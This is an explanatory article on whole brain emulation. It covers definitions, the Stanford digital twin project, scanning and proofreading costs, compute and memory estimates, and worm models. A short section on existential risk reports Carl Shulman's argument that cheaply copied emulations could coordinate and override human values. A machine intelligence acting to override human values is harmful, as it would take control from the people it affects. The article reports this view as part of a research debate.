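# Whole brain emulation: what it would take, how close it is, and whether speeding it up raises existential risk

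## What whole brain emulation is and why its pace is disputed

Whole brain emulation ("emulation" for short) means copying a particular brain into software in enough physical detail that the copy works for the same reasons as the original. Researchers would record the brain's activity, map how its cells connect, and run the result on a computer, so that signals travel through the model roughly as they did through the tissue. Nobody has done this for a human. Simplified models of the whole brain exist for a worm and a fruit fly, but they still lack features that researchers in the field consider necessary. Many of those researchers want emulation for scientific reasons, since a working copy of a brain would let them run experiments that are slow, costly or impossible on living tissue. But a human mind in software would also be a form of machine intelligence, and people who worry about where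 machine intelligence is heading disagree about whether to speed up emulation's development.

Brains work largely through neurons, cells that respond to their inputs by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a single neuron can have thousands of synapses. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of single synapses. Emulating a brain would take more than its connectome, which is like a circuit diagram with most of the component values missing. It shows the connections but much less about how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires, both of which change with experience.

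### Emulation and simulation

People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about the field. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a simulation as a model that produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same starting conditions and inputs, regardless of its internal workings. They define an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail".

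Their example is a large language model (the kind of AI behind today's chatbots) trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory, because its physical trace would have been copied, or report that no such memory was there.

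The diary holds so little information that many different brains could have written it. A model trained on it does well on questions that resemble the diary but badly on others. A bigger language model would not fix this, because the missing memory isn't in the data. More diaries would help somewhat, though even a lifetime of writing holds little information compared with the brain that produced it.

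The phrase "at a chosen level" matters because every model of a brain leaves something out. One modeller treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, another divides the neuron into compartments, and a third might include individual molecules. Nobody knows which level is enough for a faithful copy of a person, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question that only experiments can settle. The term "emulation" therefore describes how a model works inside, not how accurate it is. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum standard for emulations that includes the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the model's ability to change with experience, and they measure faithfulness separately. A crude emulation could easily predict a brain's behaviour less accurately than a good simulation does.

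They also require a model to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons to count as "whole." That threshold is sensible for comparing models of flies and fish, but a model of a human brain could omit more than eight billion neurons and still qualify.

Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 project, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Yet the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, one of whose scientists co-wrote the report, quoted him in May 2026 as calling them brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour. The second usage is correct by the definitions above. Under both usages, a language model produces human-like output in a different way from the brain.

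### The Stanford digital twin

In November 2026, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which readers could easily mistake for an attempt at emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. That is around 140 hours per person, which is a lot for brain imaging. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford declined to disclose the amount. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit volunteers.

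Two kinds of scanner will supply the data. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygenation, which rise and fall with neural activity. Stanford's powerful 7-tesla machine does this at a resolution of about a millimetre, but its timing is poor. A wearable magnetoencephalography (MEG) helmet picks up the tiny magnetic fields that neurons' currents produce outside the head. It follows activity to the millisecond but is poor at locating it, so the team needs both. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the first of ten planned campaigns, in which volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, first in one machine and then in the other. The researchers will then check the model's predictions against conditions kept out of its training,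 other groups' data and simpler models.

If all of this goes well, the result will be a model that predicts brain scans and behaviour. Why isn't that an emulation?

The most obvious limit of non-invasive methods such as fMRI and MEG is that they cannot resolve single neurons or single spikes. Researchers who mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex at the level of synapses found tens of thousands of cells, roughly 16,000 of them neurons. An fMRI measurement at the millimetre scale blends the activity of thousands of neurons into one number and contains no wiring diagram. MEG signals are also sums over many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore give non-invasive methods little space, although these methods are valuable in medicine and human neuroscience.

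Many different arrangements of neurons can yield the same scan, so even a clever model can't reliably work backwards from the blended signal to the neurons behind it. An international team recently fitted "brain twins" to the fMRI scans of 6,986 people, dividing each brain into 90 connected regions and adjusting each model until its simulated signal closely matched that person's recording. Tailoring the models to individuals improved the fit by 12% on average in the groups where the team tested this. But as The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* noted, a model can reproduce a signal without uniquely identifying the biological processes behind it.

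The Stanford team proposes that a model which has to match the fMRI, the MEG and the volunteers' behaviour all at once will give a finer picture of brain activity than any of its data, one "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". The institute labels this a hypothesis. It is interesting because each kind of data rules out some of the models that the others allow. If it is right, the project would have something comparable to recordings from electrodes inside the brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings, even from individual neurons, are often not enough to fix a model's parameters, and that experimenters also have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch what changes.

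An earlier Stanford digital twin, also an AI model, used better data to work at the level of neurons, which the human project can't record directly. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes the model, which predicts how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. Its makers still trained it on activity to predict activity, so accurate predictions don't establish that it works internally like the mouse's cortex.

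The Stanford researchers plan to train one model across many people, whereas an emulation copies one individual. Some researchers think a digital twin should also represent one individual. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, lead author of a 2026 review covered in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, reserves the term for a model that represents a specific living person and stays connected to that person's brain through new measurements. An emulation doesn't need that connection, and once running it could diverge from the original person, as a copy presumably would.

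None of this is a problem for the project's own goals. Its scientists want to know, for instance, where to intervene in a diseased brain to move it towards a healthy state, and they might learn this from a good predictive model. But the project shouldn't be read as a sign that human emulation is close.

### What the field does, and who is in it

Emulation requires three capabilities. Researchers must record the activity of a living brain, ideally neuron by neuron, while the animal senses and acts. They must also map the brain's structure down to its synapses, which they currently do by preserving the brain after death, slicing or otherwise preparing it, and imaging it under a microscope. Finally, they must turn both sets of data into a running model and connect it to a simulated or robotic body that sends it sensory input and carries out its movements.

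Recording neural activity requires a living brain, but mapping the brain's structure destroys it. To emulate a human, researchers would have to record a person's neural activity and then map the same person's brain, or learn to infer much of the activity from the structure.

Researchers still refer back to a plan for running a mind on a computer that came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Specialists in brain scanning, neuroscience, computing and nanotechnology met there to discuss what would have to happen first. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the results into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, lists the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord among the workshop participants, alongside technical people. The subject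 therefore attracted people mainly interested in how emulation would affect the world from early on.

Zanichelli and colleagues published the next survey of comparable scale seventeen years later. Schons says his account draws on more than 3,500 hours of research with his colleagues and on conversations with over 50 researchers. When he first heard people discuss running a brain on a computer, in 2023, he found the idea absurd, partly because mapping even a mouse brain would have cost so much at the time. He now thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain emulated, probably some decades from now.

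Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the goals of brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 including those in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software, though they admit the numbers are hard to pin down. They mention the field's small size partly to attract recruits, since each person's presence or absence can shape where such a small field goes. A donor with a few hundred million dollars could also shape it. Whether to hasten emulation is therefore a practical question, because a fairly small number of people could plausibly change when it arrives.

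### The dispute over hastening it

The two surveys barely address whether faster progress would be better. The organisers of the 2007 workshop set aside the social and economic consequences of emulation, and the 2025 report excludes ethical and social questions. The debate has mostly been among people who study existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part covers disasters that people survive but never recover from, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. A war that killed a large part of humanity would not count if civilisation later rebuilt itself.

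Emulation is part of that discussion because it and AI might substitute for each other, and because work on one might bring the other closer. The dispute is therefore largely about which should come first, and four views recur.

- Emulation may be a safer route to machine intelligence than AI that engineers design from scratch, because a copied brain would bring human values with it; Schons took up the subject with a related hope, that transferring thought and behaviour from human brains into AI would make AI safer.
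- Research towards emulation may speed up other AI first, a concern that Nick Bostrom has raised in his later work on machine superintelligence, since engineers could borrow the brain's working principles long before anyone could copy a whole brain.
- Emulations may be dangerous in themselves, as the researcher Carl Shulman has argued, because cheap copying could produce closely coordinated groups of them with the power to override human values.
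- Emulation may come too late to matter, because advanced AI will arrive first; Schons does not go that far, but he cites the speed of AI development as his reason for being less sure of his original hope.

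## What emulating a human brain would require

All four views rest on assumptions about how hard it would be to emulate a human brain. Researchers would have to preserve the brain, slice or expand it, image it, trace its neurons through the images, turn the traced structure into a working model, run that model, and give it a body and surroundings. Some of these steps mostly require money and machines, but turning structure into a working model depends on biology that nobody understands well yet. Before starting, researchers would have to choose how much detail to record, because imaging destroys the brain and they could not go back for anything they missed.

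### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the options as a series of levels. At the highest level, a model represents only the content of mental processes, much as a conventional AI program might. Models at lower levels represent brain regions and their connections, then the average activity of groups of neurons, then single neurons that spike. The next level, electrophysiology, adds ion channels (pores in a neuron's membrane that let charged particles through) and the voltages and currents they produce. Below that, modellers would add the chemicals in each part of the cell, then its proteins, and eventually the positions of individual molecules and their quantum interactions.

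High-level models need a small amount of very complex information, while low-level models need a huge amount of simple information, such as the position and type of each molecule. The consensus at the 2007 workshop was that the right level is probably around electrophysiology. Nobody has confirmed this, and the computing power required depends more on the level than on anything else. The roadmap's estimates for running a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the requirement as radically uncertain.

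They do think the molecular end of the range will stay infeasible for the foreseeable future. Simulations that track individual atoms typically cover trillionths to billionths of a second and reach a few millionths on the best hardware, whereas ion channels often take milliseconds to open or close. At the other end, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), allows neurons to be modelled as single points if they spike on a realistic timescale. The summary sets the threshold for "whole" at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, which is stricter than the full report's threshold.

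Between these extremes, several biological details might matter. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, support neurons and somewhat influence their signalling. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how whole populations of neurons respond, and hundreds of neuropeptides (small protein-like signals such as oxytocin) have similar effects over longer periods. Gap junctions pass electrical signals directly between neurons, but most scans miss them because they are only about 2 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. Receptor types determine how a neuron reacts to a given chemical, and two synapses that look identical under an electron microscope may have different receptors.

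Schons, writing in Asimov Press, argues that any viable emulation needs the brain's wiring, accurate neural activity, the ability to change with experience, certain non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems like hormones. He also warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing which details a model needs by recording activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual animals, using worms, fish larvae and flies. These experiments would be very informative, but a detail that makes no visible difference to a fly over an hour could still matter to a human over years.

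### Preserving, slicing and expanding the brain

Researchers preserve an animal's brain by pumping chemicals through the animal's blood vessels as they kill it. The chemicals fix the tissue in place, and the researchers then remove the brain. Doing this with a human would presumably require a volunteer who was about to die.

The images must be detailed enough to trace every fibre. The thinnest axons (the long fibres that carry spikes to other cells) are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Specialists therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measuring 10 to 20 nanometres a side.

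Electron microscopy reaches this resolution on very thin slices of tissue stained with heavy metals. Cutting a brain 93 millimetres high into slices 30 nanometres thick would yield about three million slices, each as wide as the brain. Nobody can cut slices that wide and thin, so researchers would first divide the brain into slabs about a millimetre thick. Cutting the slabs also gets harder as brains get larger. Losing or damaging a slice breaks the fibres running through it.

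In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it. A light microscope normally can't separate things closer than about 250 nanometres, but in swollen tissue it can resolve synapses. LICONN, a recent version, separates features about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth. It also shows some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses, because fluorescent antibodies can mark particular proteins, including ones that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses.

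Expanding a human brain sixteenfold in every direction would increase its volume about 4,100 times, turning 1.2 litres of tissue into nearly 5,000 litres of gel. Cutting the brain into millimetre cubes would produce 1.2 million pieces, and at an hour and a half of handling per cube, processing them would take about 900 people a year. But most expansion work so far has used sections only 50 to 70 thousandths of a millimetre thick, which would mean around twenty million pieces. Robots would probably have to do most of this work. Nobody has tried expansion at anything near this scale, and it isn't clear that tissue would swell evenly enough for the pieces to fit back together.

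### How long imaging would take

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels a second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these machines, at the higher speed, would need about four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times as large, so imaging it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

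At the lower speed, the total doubles to about 380,000 microscope-years. This agrees reasonably well with a separate estimate in the full report that scanning a human brain within a decade would need about 30,000 electron microscopes, or 300,000 microscope-years.

The only speed demonstrated for expansion microscopy at the right resolution is much lower. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain. At that rate, a microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. However, LICONN used a standard, fairly cheap microscope, and its tissue preparation does not require one so slow. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already record voxels about 56 times as fast, though at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed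 with LICONN's preparation, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

| Method | Speed assumed | Microscope-years for one human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 200 million voxels a second | about 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 100 million voxels a second | about 380,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 17 million voxels a second | about 900,000 |
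| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 56 times the demonstrated speed | about 16,000 |

The last row describes a machine that nobody has built, and it covers only one round of staining, in which a microscope can distinguish four to six kinds of protein. Copying more detail would make the scan longer, and imaging twenty kinds would take four or five rounds, or 64,000 to 80,000 microscope-years in total.

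Much of the difficulty of imaging a whole human brain comes from the resolution required. SYNAPSE, an international collaboration, has imaged tissue with X-rays at a cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a whole human brain would take a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is enough to locate cells and long fibres but not individual synapses. Imaging at 10 nanometres instead would produce 27,000 times as many voxels.

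### What the scan would cost

One rough estimate for scanning a human brain by electron microscopy is $100 billion, but this depends heavily on the price of the microscopes. Advanced ones cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and maintenance adds about as much again over three to five years. If each lasted four years, the scan would need around 48,000 of them, for a total of $48 billion to nearly $1 trillion. The $100 billion estimate therefore implies about $2 million per microscope, including maintenance. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that such microscopes can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. At $1,000 an hour, the total would be about $1.7 trillion. Mass production would surely lower these prices, but it's hard to know by how much.

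The equivalent estimate for expansion microscopy is about $4 billion. It covers 16,000 light-sheet microscopes at up to $250,000 each, enough to image a human brain in a year, but excludes staff, chemicals and extra rounds of staining. It also assumes a combination of speed and resolution that engineers have not yet achieved.

Schons instead starts with estimates for a mouse and multiplies by 1,000. This gives about $100 billion for the first human wiring map and tens of billions for each later one, since the microscopes would already be in place. He uses current prices for microscopes and storage and assumes that software will do nearly all of the proofreading. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the first complete human emulation at only tens of billions of dollars, though he allows that the real cost could easily be ten times higher. The two figures are compatible only if mapping gets much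 cheaper before anyone attempts it.

### Storing the images and tracing the neurons

Imaging a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would produce about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. The full report gives the size of this dataset as 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), at two bytes per voxel. The web summary gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, which corresponds to one byte per voxel. For comparison, all the digital storage in the world held about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Existing software can compress such images by a factor of 128 without spoiling the later tracing, which would reduce the dataset to around 0.02 zettabytes.

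Moving the data looks manageable too. Grayscale images from a year-long scan would arrive at about 600 terabits a second uncompressed, or 5 terabits compressed. Experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, already produce about 8,000 terabits a second before filtering. Storage and transmission would be a large expense, but probably not an obstacle, for a project that could afford the microscopes.

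Tracing is harder because the software that assigns each voxel to a cell sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one. Following an axon for one millimetre through 20-nanometre slices involves 50,000 images, so even very rare errors will break the traces of many long axons. People then have to find and fix the mistakes.

In the largest human sample so far, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. This estimate is crude. The sample was a thin slab, and neurons with their full length of fibre would take longer to check. But 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, and many of those are small cells that may be easier to trace.

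Better software is quickly reducing the time proofreading takes. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google, made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images, according to its developers. But the same speedup would reduce 300 billion hours of work only to about 3.6 billion, which is a year's work for nearly two million people. Mapping a human brain would therefore require almost entirely automatic proofreading.

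Another approach is to give each neuron a barcode, a combination of proteins that identifies it, so that software can match the two ends of a broken axon without tracing the stretch between them. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are about 34 million combinations, so some 2,500 neurons would have to share each one. Most of these neurons would not be connected to each other, and Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons in the whole brain would share a barcode with a cell they connect to. The bigger problem is that neurons have to make these proteins while they are alive, so a human volunteer would need gene therapy in nearly every neuron before the scan. Researchers use viruses to deliver the necessary genes, and a leading virus injected into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20% of cells in the brain.

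### From structure to a working model

To make a connectome run, modellers have to give each neuron an equation and each synapse a strength. One of the simplest options is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ is its resting value, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and V resets. A computer needs about 4 to 40 operations to simulate one such neuron for a millisecond.

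The Hodgkin–Huxley model, derived from experiments on squid, represents the sodium and potassium currents separately and requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments so that its branches can behave differently from its body. Two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, though some models use thousands.

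These equations describe signalling over milliseconds well, but modellers lack the right values to put into them. Even a model of one neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable parameters.

Researchers can estimate the settings of a neuron's model by adjusting them until the model matches the neuron's recorded activity, but many different settings often match equally well. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together and neuron C fires just afterwards. A might be driving C, or B might, or both, or a fourth neuron might be driving all three, and the recordings would look the same. A connectome rules out only the possibilities that require a missing connection. Feedback makes the problem harder, because C may also influence A. More recording helps only if the animal happens to do something that makes A and B fire separately. An experimenter can find the answer much more directly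 by making A fire on its own and watching C.

In animals, researchers can control neurons with light after genetically modifying them, a technique called optogenetics. This isn't currently viable in living people. Recording is also very limited. The best electrodes used during surgery follow up to about 100 neurons at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. Sampling all 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements every second, and Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of a human brain at this resolution will never be feasible.

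For humans, modellers would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. The proposal is to learn this relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure both the neurons' behaviour and their physical makeup, and then apply it to larger brains. Some evidence that this could work comes from one part of the mouse cortex, where researchers found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But strength is only one property of a synapse, and the same relationship might not hold throughout a human brain. Schons calls the general approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored given its promise.

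He also expects the first human models to combine data from many people, since no single brain will supply enough. The result would be a generic human brain rather than a copy of anyone. Copying a particular person would require a map of that person's wiring and a reliable way to infer everything else from it.

### The update rules

The brain also changes as it runs, on several timescales. Over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, a synapse becomes temporarily weaker or stronger depending on its recent activity, and fairly simple models fit this well. Over minutes to hours, synapses change strength in ways that last. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The rules that govern these changes are called update rules, and scientists understand them less well for the slower changes.

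Modellers have candidate formulas for how synapses change strength. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The basic version fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate versions fit laboratory experiments better, but those experiments use artificial patterns of stimulation, and nobody knows how well the formulas hold during ordinary brain activity.

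The data that would settle this is very difficult to get. To learn how a synapse changes over a day, a researcher needs to examine it at the start and again at the end, in enough detail to see the change. But the high-resolution methods destroy the tissue, so they capture each synapse only once. Comparing different brains doesn't help, because no two brains have matching synapses.

Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in controlled ways and preserve them at chosen moments. Each sample would still give only one final state, and neurons in a dish have no sleep, stress or normal hormones, all of which affect learning. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. At roughly $30 to $100 each, a million would cost up to $100 million and a hundred million up to $10 billion, which is more than the lower estimates for the scan itself.

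Simulating the molecules would avoid the destruction, since a program can record every molecule at every step, but it is currently far more expensive. One simulation followed about a thousand molecules in a single dendritic spine (the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits) for ten seconds of simulated time, which took a supercomputer node about ten days.

A human model run without update rules would be a frozen emulation. It might understand a question and answer it sensibly, but a few minutes later it would have no memory of the exchange. Approximate rules would avoid this, but they could change how the emulation learns and feels, much as some drugs do in people. If people differ mainly in their wiring and much less in their update rules, researchers could reuse most of their work on the rules for each new brain.

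### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two computing scenarios, both for frozen emulations. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken with use and then recover.

In the detailed scenario, the computer updates everything 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Each neuron takes about 3.5 million operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁷ for all 86 billion neurons. Each synapse takes only about 80,000, but with 170 trillion synapses, they account for about 98% of the total of roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Estimates of the number of synapses in the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the true requirement could be about six times higher even if everything else is right.

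Nvidia's H100, an AI chip commonly used as a unit for this much computing, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the detailed scenario would need around 209,000 of them. The chip's advertised speed is much higher, but it comes from circuits specialised for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. Those circuits are little use for a brain model, which consists mostly of small, scattered updates.

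This weakens one of the more optimistic comparisons in the full report, which puts human emulation within the capabilities of systems like xAI's Colossus. The comparison uses a figure of more than 100 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for 100,000 H100s, which relies on the specialised circuits. On the ordinary circuits, they would perform about 7 × 10¹⁸, or 13 × 10¹⁸ with less precise numbers. Either figure is too low for the detailed scenario, though a cluster a few times larger than the one the report describes would be enough.

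Memory speed would limit an emulation before calculation speed did, because a chip has to fetch a synapse's data from memory before it can update the synapse. At 16 bytes per synapse, the data fill about 2,700 terabytes, and reading all of it 10,000 times a second means moving 27 million terabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take nine million chips. The links between chips are another bottleneck, because neurons on one chip send spikes to neurons on others. Both problems have been getting worse, since peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by a factor of 1.4.

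Most of this reading is unnecessary, however. Neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second, and the state of a synapse decays predictably between spikes. An event-driven program can therefore leave a synapse alone until the next spike arrives, then calculate its current state. If neurons fire once a second on average, this cuts the number of operations about fortyfold and reduces memory traffic to around 11,000 terabytes a second. But chips are inefficient at such scattered reading, and if they ran at a tenth of their peak rate, keeping up would still take about 36,000 H100s.

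Idle synapses still take up memory, so capacity also becomes a limit. One estimate is that an emulation with update rules would need 3 to 5 petabytes of memory and would run on 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. These figures are not quite consistent, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them. Even 40,000 chips would be enough only for the low end of the memory estimate.

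The smaller chip counts depend on compression. The model could take up no more than 1.6 petabytes to fit on 20,000 chips, or 0.8 petabytes to fit on 10,000. Storing many of its values at half precision would reduce it to about 3.5 petabytes. Modellers would then have to delete about 54% of the synapses to fit it on 20,000 chips, or 77% to fit it on 10,000, starting with the weakest. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after losing that many, and deleting them seems at odds with making a faithful copy.

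Using newer chips is a more promising way to reduce the number needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fit on roughly 10,000 to 17,000 of them with no synapses deleted. All these estimates cover only running an emulation. Fitting its parameters could also take a lot of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues don't attempt a general estimate because the amount varies so much between models.

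### Why emulations would run at about human speed

People often imagine emulations thinking thousands of times faster than we do. On hardware like this, even ten times would be difficult.

The detailed model moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and each step depends on the one before. During each step the chips must update their neurons, exchange spikes and synchronise. They must finish within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to run the model in real time, within 20 to run it at five times real time, and within one to run it at a hundred times.

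With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes around 11 microseconds to update them. At five times real time, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for everything else, including exchanging spikes. At ten times, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the updates. Adding chips would shorten the calculation, but more chips would then have to communicate, and one round trip across the network takes about a microsecond. At a hundred times real time, that is the whole step. Programmers can ease this limit somewhat because spikes in a real brain take time to travel between distant regions, and they needn't arrive any sooner in the model. But the limit remains for neighbouring neurons on different chips.

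Actual simulations are much slower than these calculations allow. The largest so far covered 86 billion very simple neurons on about 14,000 chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, mainly because the chips spent so much time waiting for data from one another.

Neuromorphic computers, which are designed for spiking neurons, might do better. The largest, Intel's Hala Point, supports about 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Around 75 such machines could hold a human brain's neurons, but its synapses would require more than 1,300. Neuromorphic computers work best with simple, event-driven neurons, and the continuous Hodgkin-Huxley equations are hard to adapt to them. If simple neurons were enough for a faithful copy, emulations could be cheaper and faster than the detailed scenario implies.

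### A body and surroundings

A brain with no input and no way to act would probably not stay normal for long, since people who lose sensory or motor connections show lasting changes in brain function. Researchers would therefore have to turn simulated light, sound and touch into spike patterns the emulation can use, and turn its motor signals into movement or speech. Cochlear implants already do something like this for hearing. The emulation's body could be a robot or a character in a virtual world, and engineers have good software for simulating muscles, skeletons and physical contact.

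It's less clear how closely the body would have to resemble the original. A close match might matter because a person's skills depend on the length and weight of their limbs, and because hormones and other chemicals from the body constantly affect mood and motivation. An emulation in a generic body might have to relearn how to walk, and without the right chemistry it might not feel like itself. But people who lose limbs, receive transplanted organs or replace failing senses with implants remain recognisably the same, with the same memories. If long-term memory and personality are mostly in the brain, a fairly basic body could be enough, as long as the emulation can adapt to it. A frozen emulation couldn't adapt, so the missing update rules matter here too.

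A body would also let researchers test whether the emulation works. One proposed test is to put a virtual animal in unfamiliar situations and see whether anyone can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. A stricter test is to compare the model's internal activity with recordings and accept differences no larger than the brain's own variation between trials. Researchers can attempt the stricter test in a fish larva. With a human, they would have recordings from only a tiny fraction of the neurons, so they would have to judge the emulation mostly by what it said and did, and a good simulation could also get that right.

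## What has been mapped and emulated so far

Most emulation research uses a worm, the zebrafish larva, the fruit fly or the mouse. Nobody has faithfully emulated any of them. Some brains are easy to map and others are easy to record, and researchers don't yet have both a complete map and complete recordings for any animal. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates the share of each animal's neurons that researchers have recorded individually, shown in the last column below.

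| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to the synapse | Neurons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | complete, in several individuals | about 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete, in one female and one male | about 1% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain, mostly without proofreading | about 2% |
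| Human | about 86 billion | about a millionth of the brain | close to 0% |

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. It crawls towards food, sleeps, and learns to associate smells with food or harm. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Their map was a composite of five worms, but other teams have since mapped about ten individuals.

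Forty years later there is still no convincing digital worm, and sceptics often hold this against the whole idea of emulation. An ordinary computer can run a detailed model of 300 neurons, so computing power can't be the reason. The main problem is that the wiring doesn't reveal how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most worm neurons probably signal with graded voltages rather than spikes. To measure these voltages with an electrode, researchers have to dissect and immobilise the worm, and can then record only one or a few cells at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that modellers have such recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and fill the gaps by analogy with other species.

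The connectome also doesn't fully show where signals go. One team activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often took routes that couldn't be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, so a model that combines data from several worms may not match any of them.

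OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, built the first detailed model of the worm's neurons and body together. The simulated neurons drove the muscles but received no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, adds this feedback. Its simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons respond, 96 muscles contract, and the movement changes what it senses next. As a result, the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does.

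BAAIWorm covers 136 neurons, less than half the worm's nervous system, but models them in considerable detail, with many compartments per neuron and 14 types of ion channel. Its builders checked five representative neurons against electrode recordings and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled whole-brain recordings, without requiring each synapse to match the neurotransmitter used by the real one. The match is close, with a mean squared error of 0.076 between the simulated and recorded correlations, but this is weak evidence that the mechanism is right because the builders had tuned the model towards the same kind of data. The model reproduces only one kind of movement and, like every other worm model, leaves out neuropeptides.

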